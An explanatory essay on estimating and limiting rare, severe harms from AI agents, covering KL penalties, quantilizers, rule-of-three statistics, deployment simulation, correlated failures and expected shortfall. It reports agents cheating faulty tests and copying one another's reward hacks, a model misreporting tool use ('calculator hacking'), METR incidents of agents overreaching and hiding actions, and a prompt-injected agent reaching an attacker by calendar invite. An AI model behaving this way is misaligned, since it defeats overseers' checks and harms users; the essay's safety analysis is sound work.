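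"Catastrophic" here means that training fails to make the policy more useful despite enormous reward, not necessarily that it does damage. If true usefulness has a light tail, Theorem 2 applies to it, so at vanishing KL divergence the policy is no more useful than the base model.

The theorems also don't show that training would find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed penalty weight, reward and divergence would both keep growing. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed cap. Once the average reward is large, making the rare exploit more extreme increases reward more than keeping ordinary answers good does.

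"Catastrophic Goodhart" (2024) reported reassuring measurements for the models of the time. It scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger of the two, Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for one ambiguous result on random sequences. The paper also reported a search for sequences that Starling overrated. A policy that produced the best sequence found 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats because Llama would almost never write that sequence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

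In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on deliberately heavy-tailed rewards and on rewards open to attack through particular tokens. In both cases, a KL penalty controlled the extreme rewards less well than penalties from the Rényi family. The experiments support the mechanism, but they don't measure how often real reward models have heavy tails.

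A light tail isn't enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues note that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true performance fell under heavy optimisation, and suggest that outputs with large errors also tended to be less useful. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that even a small, bounded error can do harm. In their model, an automated judge slightly overrates a few bad outputs that the base model hardly ever produces. Suppose there are 100 of these outputs, with a combined probability of one in a million, and the KL penalty is weak enough that training against this judge makes them the majority of outputs. Experts then label samples from the base model and correct the judge wherever they find a mistake. By the paper's theorem, after 70 million labels there is still a 95% chance that the trained model produces bad outputs at least 10% of the time.

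The proposed remedy is to train against the flawed judge first, sample from the resulting model with extra weight on its rarer outputs, and have experts label the samples. About 1,500 labels are enough in the same example. The method also reduced the problem in experiments on clinical notes and on flattery of users. It requires expert time and the assumption that the judge's errors stay within a known range.

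### KL penalties in current training

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) could still say that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL limit. Published practice has since become mixed, especially for models trained to reason. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets the KL penalty to zero, citing evidence that this improves performance. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a standard training method reached 53.4% average accuracy with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *APO* (2025) found that models without the penalty learned faster at first but later got worse at reasoning and forgot earlier abilities. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training without a penalty collapsed when rewards came only at the end of a task, but it uses a penalty weight of only 0.001 in some language-model runs.

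These comparisons measure accuracy and stability but not rare harmful actions, so a developer who drops the penalty because accuracy holds up has learned little about how dropping it affects the risk of such actions.

### When the base model is an imitator

Developers would like an agent to stay close to a trusted policy, such as the behaviour of careful engineers, but they only have a model trained to imitate such people. Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to the imitator does not guarantee staying close to the engineers. Suppose the engineers would never delete the production database, but the imitator can't rule that out and gives it a probability of one in a million. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the engineers.

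The difference matters most in unprecedented situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the engineers behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the engineers well, another makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts whichever actions maximise the agent's reward. If describing the event and the reward takes 20 extra bits, the second program starts with about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the first one's weight, and no data from before the event can distinguish the two.

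When the event occurs, the imitator still assigns the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of roughly one in a million. Switching to that behaviour permanently adds 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats, to the KL divergence only once, however long the agent continues. More data on the engineers helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that they become rarer more slowly than any computable function that grows to infinity.

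No computer can run that imitator, so the experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model released in 2023. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. With KL divergence limited to 20 nats over a 256-token conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's 89% of the time. A limit of 10 nats reduced the silence but didn't prevent it, and GPT-3.5-turbo still preferred the original model's transcripts 85% of the time.

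The experiment had only a handful of training runs, and the teacher's condescending silence was not catastrophic. But the result shows why a small average KL divergence per token is a poor safeguard, since 10 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token. If the base model would perform an action in one task in a billion, a limit of 10 nats per task allows an agent to perform it in up to 52% of tasks.

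Limiting total variation distance would be worse, even if the base policy copied the engineers perfectly. Moving 1% of the probability to an action the engineers never take increases the distance as much as moving it to one they often take. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest possible expected reward. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could therefore delete the database 1% of the time, even though its base policy never would.

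A limit on KL divergence from a base policy rules out any action the base policy never takes, because taking it would make the divergence infinite. But language models normally give every possible text some positive probability, so the limit rules out a catastrophic action this way only if developers have set its probability in the base policy to zero by other means.

Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the engineers it imitates would act, and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. If the true hypothesis is in the set, a KL limit to this imitator is at least as strict as a KL limit to the engineers themselves. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. The approach requires people on call, and the agent may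 refuse to act and can't stray far from what humans would do. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### Other limits and what they cost

Bounding the reward is the simplest remedy that Kwa and colleagues discuss. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the exact solution of the penalised problem can't make any output more than e^(B/η) times as likely as before. To keep that factor below 1,000, the penalty weight η has to be at least B/6.9. With a weight of B/1,000, the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to offer any protection. Bounding can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that, if developers clip its rewards, has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

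A direct limit on the largest probability ratio between the trained and base policies bounds expected harm for any reward. If no action can become more than R times as likely as under the base policy, expected harm can't exceed R times the base policy's, however heavy the tail of the harm distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove that weaker limits from the same Rényi family also keep the average reward finite, for a class of heavy tails that excludes power laws such as 1/t².

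Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limit how much more likely any action can become than under the base policy. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10%, weighted by their base probabilities. No action becomes more than ten times as likely, so the expected harm is at most ten times the base policy's. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

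A KL limit constrains rare actions much less than quantilization does. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from its base policy, and can raise the probability of a deletion from 10⁻⁹ to at most 10⁻⁸. Another policy with the same divergence could raise it to 13%.

But the ratio limit also applies to unusually good actions. If the base policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer solves it at most once in 100,000. If an agent quantilizes each step separately, the tenfold increases multiply, so a harmful plan of nine unusual steps could become a billion times more likely. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the safety guarantee also fails if the unstated effects of actions can be arbitrarily good as well as bad, because large benefits can then hide large harms in the base policy's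 average. In the paper's three simulated tasks, quantilizers always beat agents that maximised the flawed reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this trade-off more generally. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that fully maximises a fixed, imperfect reward ends in catastrophe unless the reward contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. The paper also proves that, for some reward and some strength of KL penalty, the agent does better than the safe baseline, but the proof doesn't provide a way to find that strength.

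Penalties on actions also miss how small changes in behaviour can add up. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) simulated diabetes treatment and rewarded an agent partly for saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy but drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise differences in the occupancy measure, the distribution of the states an agent visits and the actions it takes there, using the chi-squared divergence instead of KL.

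| Training in the glucose simulation | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from penalising divergence in the states an agent visits, rather than in the actions it chooses. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot giving single replies, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools over many steps.

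Limiting chi-squared divergence constrains a single rare action more tightly than setting the same limit on KL divergence. With a chi-squared limit of 0.01, deletions can rise from 1 in a billion to about 3 in a million. With a KL limit of 0.01, they can rise to 8 in 10,000. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward improves whenever the gain in the flawed reward, measured in standard deviations, exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy.

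Both χ² and r are hard to estimate when the harm is rare. No formula gives the χ² divergence between occupancy measures directly, so developers have to train another network to estimate it from samples. Sample estimates of the correlation r can also be badly wrong. Suppose a flawed reward matches the true one except that it ignores deletions, which cost $10 million and happen once in a billion actions, while ordinary rewards vary by about $1. The correlation is 1 in any sample without a deletion, but its true value is about 0.003.

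## How much can a run of clean observations rule out?

A log without a deletion doesn't prove that the agent never deletes databases, but it does limit how often it can be doing so. Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each action, independently of its other actions. The chance of n actions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

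(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Its error rate is 5%, meaning that an agent that fails more often than 3/n has less than a 5% chance of a clean run. For an error rate of 1%, the bound is 4.6/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients.

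The table applies the rule to agents that together take a billion actions a day. The last column gives the chance of a clean run of that length from the agent in the running example, which deletes a database once in a million actions.

| Clean actions | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate | Chance of a clean run at a true rate of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 99% |
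| 200,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 15,000 | 82% |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 | 37% |
| 3 million | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 5% |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | practically zero |

Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion takes about 3 billion clean actions, unless the operator extrapolates from less severe events or uses a sampling method that makes failures more common.

Clean runs are much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the example of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of completing all 520 without one. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59%. Short tests in robotics have the same problem. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), robot skills had to complete 100 episodes without a safety abort. A skill with a true abort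 rate of 1% would pass that test 37% of the time, and one skill that passed did abort later.

### From one action to many

If each action independently fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or about 1 − e^(−Np) for small p. With a failure rate of one in a million, that chance is 63% over a million actions and 95% over 3 million. Even with a rate of one in a billion, an agent that takes a million actions a day has a 31% chance of failing at least once within a year.

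To keep the chance of any failure in the next N actions below 1%, the probability of failure per action, p, has to be below about 0.01/N. Showing this takes about 300N clean actions by the rule of three. An operator who wants that assurance for one day of work needs about 300 days of clean testing at the same pace.

Such strict requirements are not unusual in engineering. Civil aviation standards require fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend the figure as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a roughly 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

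Some disasters take several steps, and testers can start an agent at each step separately. The risk these tests imply for the whole task depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails a step. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four steps, each of which the agent has failed ten times out of ten. They ask how many single-step attempts the agent can make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

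### How far the prior decides the answer

To estimate the probability that the agent is dangerous, an operator needs more than the rule of three. They also need a prior, meaning a judgement of how likely each failure rate was before the test. Suppose the operator initially considers rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ equally likely. After 200,000 clean actions, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 45%. After 3 million, it is about 5%. If the operator had initially given the higher rate a 1% probability, it would still be 0.8% after 200,000 clean actions, so the result of a test that short depends mostly on the prior.

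When any failure rate p between 0 and 1 is possible, statisticians often use a Beta(a, b) prior, with density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). It works like a record of a + b earlier trials, of which a were failures. After n clean trials, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n), with mean a/(a + b + n). If a = b = 1, every rate is equally likely at first, and the 95% upper bound is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three.

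Other priors give very different bounds. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might have expected the new one to be similar, with a 95% chance of a rate below 0.75%. With that prior, the same 167 patients give a bound of 0.11%. Even the priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance give different bounds, ranging in this example from 1.8% down to almost zero.

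Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to running time. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. A clean run of any length therefore gives only an even chance of another as long. Without other evidence, it takes a billion failure-free hours to establish a median time to failure of a billion hours. With only 1,000 hours of testing, an observer can arrive at a median of a million hours only by essentially believing in it beforehand. That belief could come from a simple design or from experience with similar products, but Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence supports only modest claims for complex software.

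### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Kaur also points out that a clean test on one mix of requests puts no limit on the failure rate for another mix, because all the failures may come from requests the test rarely includes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reduce this problem at OpenAI by replaying real conversations. They take chats that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each chat off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the results of a tool. After release, the same grader checks real traffic, which shows how accurate the forecasts were.

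OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dated August 2025 to March 2026. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the actual rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's existing test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7 (54%).

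For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its largest miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have given 11.0. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live one, which better engineering could reduce.

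Williams and colleagues also registered in advance how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit of real traffic to find it. The threshold was about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would give 1 in 230,000 for their sample of roughly 700,000 conversations, but it applies only if someone notices the first case. They instead assumed that the audit would reliably notice only behaviours that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. A behaviour at the threshold would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4, but a behaviour just below the threshold could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies.

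OpenAI reports that the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The deletion in the running example is five times rarer. Both publications warn that a simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but they note that this could still miss failures that depend on a new model's new abilities. OpenAI continues to use adversarial tests for such risks.

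Most of this evidence concerns single chat replies. For agents, the researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees, using another model to imitate the tools' responses. A model asked to pick out the real session from the simulated one did no better than chance. By the rule of three, a sample of that size with no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 40,000 sessions.

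Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional evaluations. The grader may also miss failures. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about whether the test would register a failure now matter more. If there is a 1% chance that a grader can't recognise a particular kind of failure at all, running it on more conversations won't reduce that chance.

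### When observations are not independent

The calculations so far assume that each action is an independent trial. But copies of one model have the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail is likely to make the others fail too. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even programs written by separate teams fail together more often than if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for any program.

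Suppose a clean test of 200,000 actions consists of 1,000 tasks with 200 actions each. If the actions within a task always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 1,000 independent trials. If they are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of observations by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group.

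| Correlation ρ within tasks | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 3 | 67,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 9,600 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ |

Kaur cautions that using the effective sample in the rule of three gives only a rough approximation, and prefers a model in which the failure rate varies between groups according to a beta distribution. For ρ = 0.1, that model gives a bound of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is a third of the figure in the table but still seven times the bound for independent actions. The operator can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because it contains no failures, and has to get the value from elsewhere. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures published by AI developers, none of which reported how strongly the test results depended on one another.

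Correlation also makes failures come in bursts. Suppose the agent from the running example takes a million actions a day, but on one day in 100, a shared fault makes it delete 100 databases. The average is still one deletion per million actions, but the chance of any deletion on a given day is 1%, compared with 63% if deletions were independent. A month of testing has a 74% chance of being clean, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of one deletion per 10 million actions, a tenth of the true rate.

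A shared cause can also undermine safety arguments that multiply probabilities. If a disaster takes two independent steps, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that both succeed is 1 in a million. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which one hidden condition decides both steps, which raises the chance to 1 in 1,000.

Failure rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing its system prompts (the standing instructions given to the model) during those deployments. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repair except another long run without failures.

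Agents can also copy failures from one another. In an experiment with 100 Google DeepMind agents, one found a way to trick the software that checked mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes exploits that seem to have spread through a message board, but cautions that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

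Controlled experiments separate the two explanations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 of them, with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who could see their teammates' earlier work, 94% cheated if it included a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% if it was all honest. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

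Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These figures come from programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often one arises by itself. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But for models that do copy, testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate the failure rate in a team, and testing a whole team gives far fewer independent observations than the team has members. With a correlation of 0.1 between agents in the same network, 256 agents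 provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

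## How should rare, severe harm be weighted?

To weight actions by harm, operators need a scale of severity. Money is convenient because dollar losses add up, so one loss of $10 million counts as much as 10,000 losses of $1,000. Counts of destroyed records also add up, but a count gives a patient's medical history the same weight as an old error log. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for grading what agents do, therefore rates several properties separately. Harm intensity covers the direct effect, such as a transfer of $500 or $500,000. Scale is the number of people, files or services the action touches. Further ratings cover how vulnerable the victim is and how much else depends on the affected system. Another covers whether anyone can reverse the effect in practice, since deleting a leaked email from the server doesn't help if a stranger has already read it.

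*Ajar* (2026), a method for measuring how much access agent defences leave open, uses two of these properties to sort the calls that a defence should block into harm tiers. The tiers depend on whether anyone can undo a call and how far its effects reach. Each tier has a weight, so a defence scores more for blocking a bank transfer than for blocking a calendar lookup.

An action's reach also depends on the agent's permissions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts a formula that banks use for loans. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius". If an agent makes a harmful change in 1 task in 100,000, and the change costs 1,000 customers $1,000 each, the expected harm is $10 per task. Halving the number of customers the agent's access token covers halves the expected harm, even if the agent behaves no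 better.

Many evaluations use ordinal ratings, which rank actions by severity without measuring how much worse one is than another. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) uses a seven-level scale. A completed action is L2 if it is reversible and affects only the agent's own user, L3 if it is irreversible, L4 if it reaches someone else or shared data, and L5 if it gives someone lasting access. L6 is a chain of increasingly severe actions. The paper applies the scale to AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. For GPT-4o mini, one defence lowered the share of successful attacks from 48% to 40%, while the number of episodes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three out of 50. That rise could easily be luck, because even if the defence made no difference, at least three of the four episodes would occur in the runs with the defence 31% of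 the time.

In another defence, removing dangerous tools cut the attack success rate from 40% to 0%, but one agent that could no longer send email reached the attacker through a calendar invitation. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it missed the invitation. The invitation is L4 on the seven-level scale, one level above an irreversible deletion that ruins the user's own company.

### METR's ratings and the problem with capped scores

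METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates incidents by overreach and deception rather than damage. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each rating has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the task to resisting an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier by judging how hard the same feat would have been for a human and how hard the deception would have been to discover.

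The agents combined overreach with deception in 25 of the incidents, and in five they took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. These ratings help assess how close agents are to escaping control, but they don't measure harm. An agent that wiped out a company's data by honest mistake wouldn't be in the catalogue. The incidents also can't show how common each tier is. METR picked the 18 incidents from its own tests out of more than 100 cases of cheating because they looked interesting, and it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

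Scores with a maximum have a different defect. Suppose a judge model rates harm from 0 to 10 and gives a 10 to any loss of $1 million or more. A loss of $1 million and a loss of $1 billion then get the same score, and no later weighting of the scores can recover the difference. If an agent causes either loss once in a million actions, it adds 0.00001 to the average score. A misfiled document with a score of 1 adds the same amount if it happens once in 100,000 actions.

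The judge in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the agent "fully and unambiguously" did something harmful. That scale is sensible for collecting examples of failures, but it mostly measures how complete and certain the harm is rather than how severe it is. Broad severity levels also lose detail. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, level 4 of 5 covers both financial losses from $100 million to $10 billion and up to a million deaths, which builds in a choice about how to trade money against lives.

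A logarithmic score has no maximum, but people have to convert scores back to losses before averaging. If a $1,000 loss scores 3 and a $1 billion loss scores 9, the average score is 6, which corresponds to $1 million, although the average loss is about $500 million.

### Two agents with the same average loss

Suppose agent A loses $1,000 on 1% of tasks, and agent B loses $1 million on 1 task in 100,000. Both lose an average of $10 per task. Value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) describe what that average hides. VaR at level α is the α quantile of the loss. ES, which many papers call conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases:

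ES_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from α to 1.

At the 99.9% level, ES is the average loss over the worst 100 of every 100,000 tasks. For agent B, one of those 100 tasks costs $1 million and the other 99 cost nothing, so ES is $10,000.

| Level | VaR of A | VaR of B | ES of A | ES of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | $0 | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
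| 99.999% | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 99.9999% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Whether the agents look different depends on the level. At 99.9%, VaR makes B look harmless and A look risky, while ES ranks B as riskier than A. At 97.5%, ES is the same for both, because all of each agent's losses fall within the worst 2.5% of tasks and ES is therefore just the average loss multiplied by 40. An operator who switches from averages to ES at 95% or 97.5% may therefore learn nothing new about an agent that rarely fails.

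In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that gives ES without first finding VaR:

ES_α = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/(1 − α) }.

Here L is the loss, and VaR is the value of c that minimises the expression. For agent B at 99.9%, each dollar added to c raises the first term by a dollar and lowers the second by only a cent, so the best c is zero and ES is $10/0.001, or $10,000. For agent A, each added dollar lowers the second term by $10 until c reaches $1,000, so the best c is $1,000. Because the formula contains only an average, developers can minimise ES with standard optimisation methods.

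Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the approach to losses that jump between separate values, as these agents' losses do. A common shortcut defines ES as the average of all losses above VaR. Embrechts and colleagues (2014), in *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5*, give this as correct for continuous distributions, but it can fail badly when losses jump. For agent B at 99.9%, VaR is zero and the correct ES is $10,000. Averaging all losses above VaR gives $1 million, and averaging all losses at or above VaR gives $10.

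### Coherence and the Basel rules

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that a risk measure should have. An agent that loses at least as much as another in every case should have at least as much risk (monotonicity). Adding a certain loss of $100 should raise the risk by $100 (translation invariance), and doubling every loss should double the risk (positive homogeneity). The combined risk of two activities should be no more than the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity).

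ES has all four properties, but VaR lacks subadditivity. At 99.9%, agent B's VaR is zero for one task and also for 100 independent tasks together, because the chance of any loss across the 100 is just under 0.1%. With 101 tasks the chance is just over 0.1%, and VaR jumps to $1 million. A company that approved the 101 tasks one at a time by their VaR would get a total of zero and conclude that it had no risk. The ES of the 101 tasks together is about $1,000,500, slightly less than the $1,010,000 sum of their separate ES figures.

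Banking regulators met these problems earlier. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, had long used VaR at 99% to decide how much capital banks need against trading losses. Embrechts and colleagues list three weaknesses: VaR doesn't show how large losses beyond its threshold will be, nobody can estimate it well at high confidence levels, and the VaR of a combined portfolio can exceed the sum of its parts' VaRs. After the financial crisis, the Committee cited VaR's "inability to capture tail risk". FindKnowDo's *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk* quotes the Committee as expecting ES to capture tail risk more prudently in periods of market stress.

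The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* now requires ES at 97.5% instead of VaR at 99%. The two are almost equal for normally distributed losses, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, but they differ more when the tail is heavy. If P(L > u) = 1/u², ES at 97.5% is 12.6 and VaR at 99% is 10. Banks must also calibrate ES to the 12-month period in which their current portfolio would have lost the most, looking back to at least 2007.

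Using the 97.5% level for AI agents would be a mistake, as the table shows. Trading desks make or lose money every day, so their worst 2.5% of days include many different losses, but the worst 2.5% of an agent's tasks may be almost entirely harmless. Defaults are rarer than trading losses, so the Basel rules on defaults are a closer parallel. They keep VaR, but at 99.9% over a year, though they state that robust direct checks against past outcomes aren't possible at that level. They also forbid banks to assume that any borrower's annual chance of default is below 0.03%, however good its record.

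### Scoring forecasts of expected shortfall

When the Committee proposed the change, Embrechts objected in Risk.net's *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* that nobody could properly test ES forecasts against outcomes. Averages and quantiles have scoring functions that give the true value the best expected score, but ES has none. For example, an agent C that loses $1 million on 1 task in a million has a 99.9% ES of $1,000, the same as agent A's. If a coin flip decides which of them does each task, the ES of the mixture is about $1,500. But a scoring function that made $1,000 the best report for both A and C would wrongly make it the best report for the mixture too, because the expected penalty for the mixture is the average of the two agents' expected penalties.

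This is a milder problem than the one for quantities such as the worst possible loss, which no proper score can separate reliably. As Brehmer and Strokorb recount, Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that a scoring function can reward the true VaR and ES together. One such function, for a reported VaR of v, a reported ES of e above zero and an actual loss of y, is

[v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − α)]/e + ln e.

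By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, for any e, the expected value of the square bracket is lowest when v is the true VaR, where it equals the true ES. This leaves ES/e + ln e, which is lowest when e is the true ES.

The score can therefore compare forecasts fairly in the long run. But like the logarithmic score for a deletion, it ranks the more optimistic forecast as better until the first loss, which takes an average of 100,000 tasks for agent B.

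### Is expected harm enough?

One side of the dispute over weighting holds that expected harm is enough if each severity counts all the harm done. If losing $1 million would bankrupt a small firm, the severity should include what its staff and customers lose, as well as the firm's own money. The harm from different tasks can then be added up. An operator that runs a billion independent tasks with agent B can expect 10,000 losses, give or take about 1%, totaling $10 billion, the same expected total as with agent A.

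Extra weight on the tail can lead to a worse choice, because ES at a high level doesn't measure how often ordinary harm occurs. Suppose agent D loses $2,000 on 10% of tasks. Its ES at 99.9% is $2,000, a fifth of agent B's, so an operator who looks only at ES would choose D. But D loses an average of $200 per task, 20 times as much as B.

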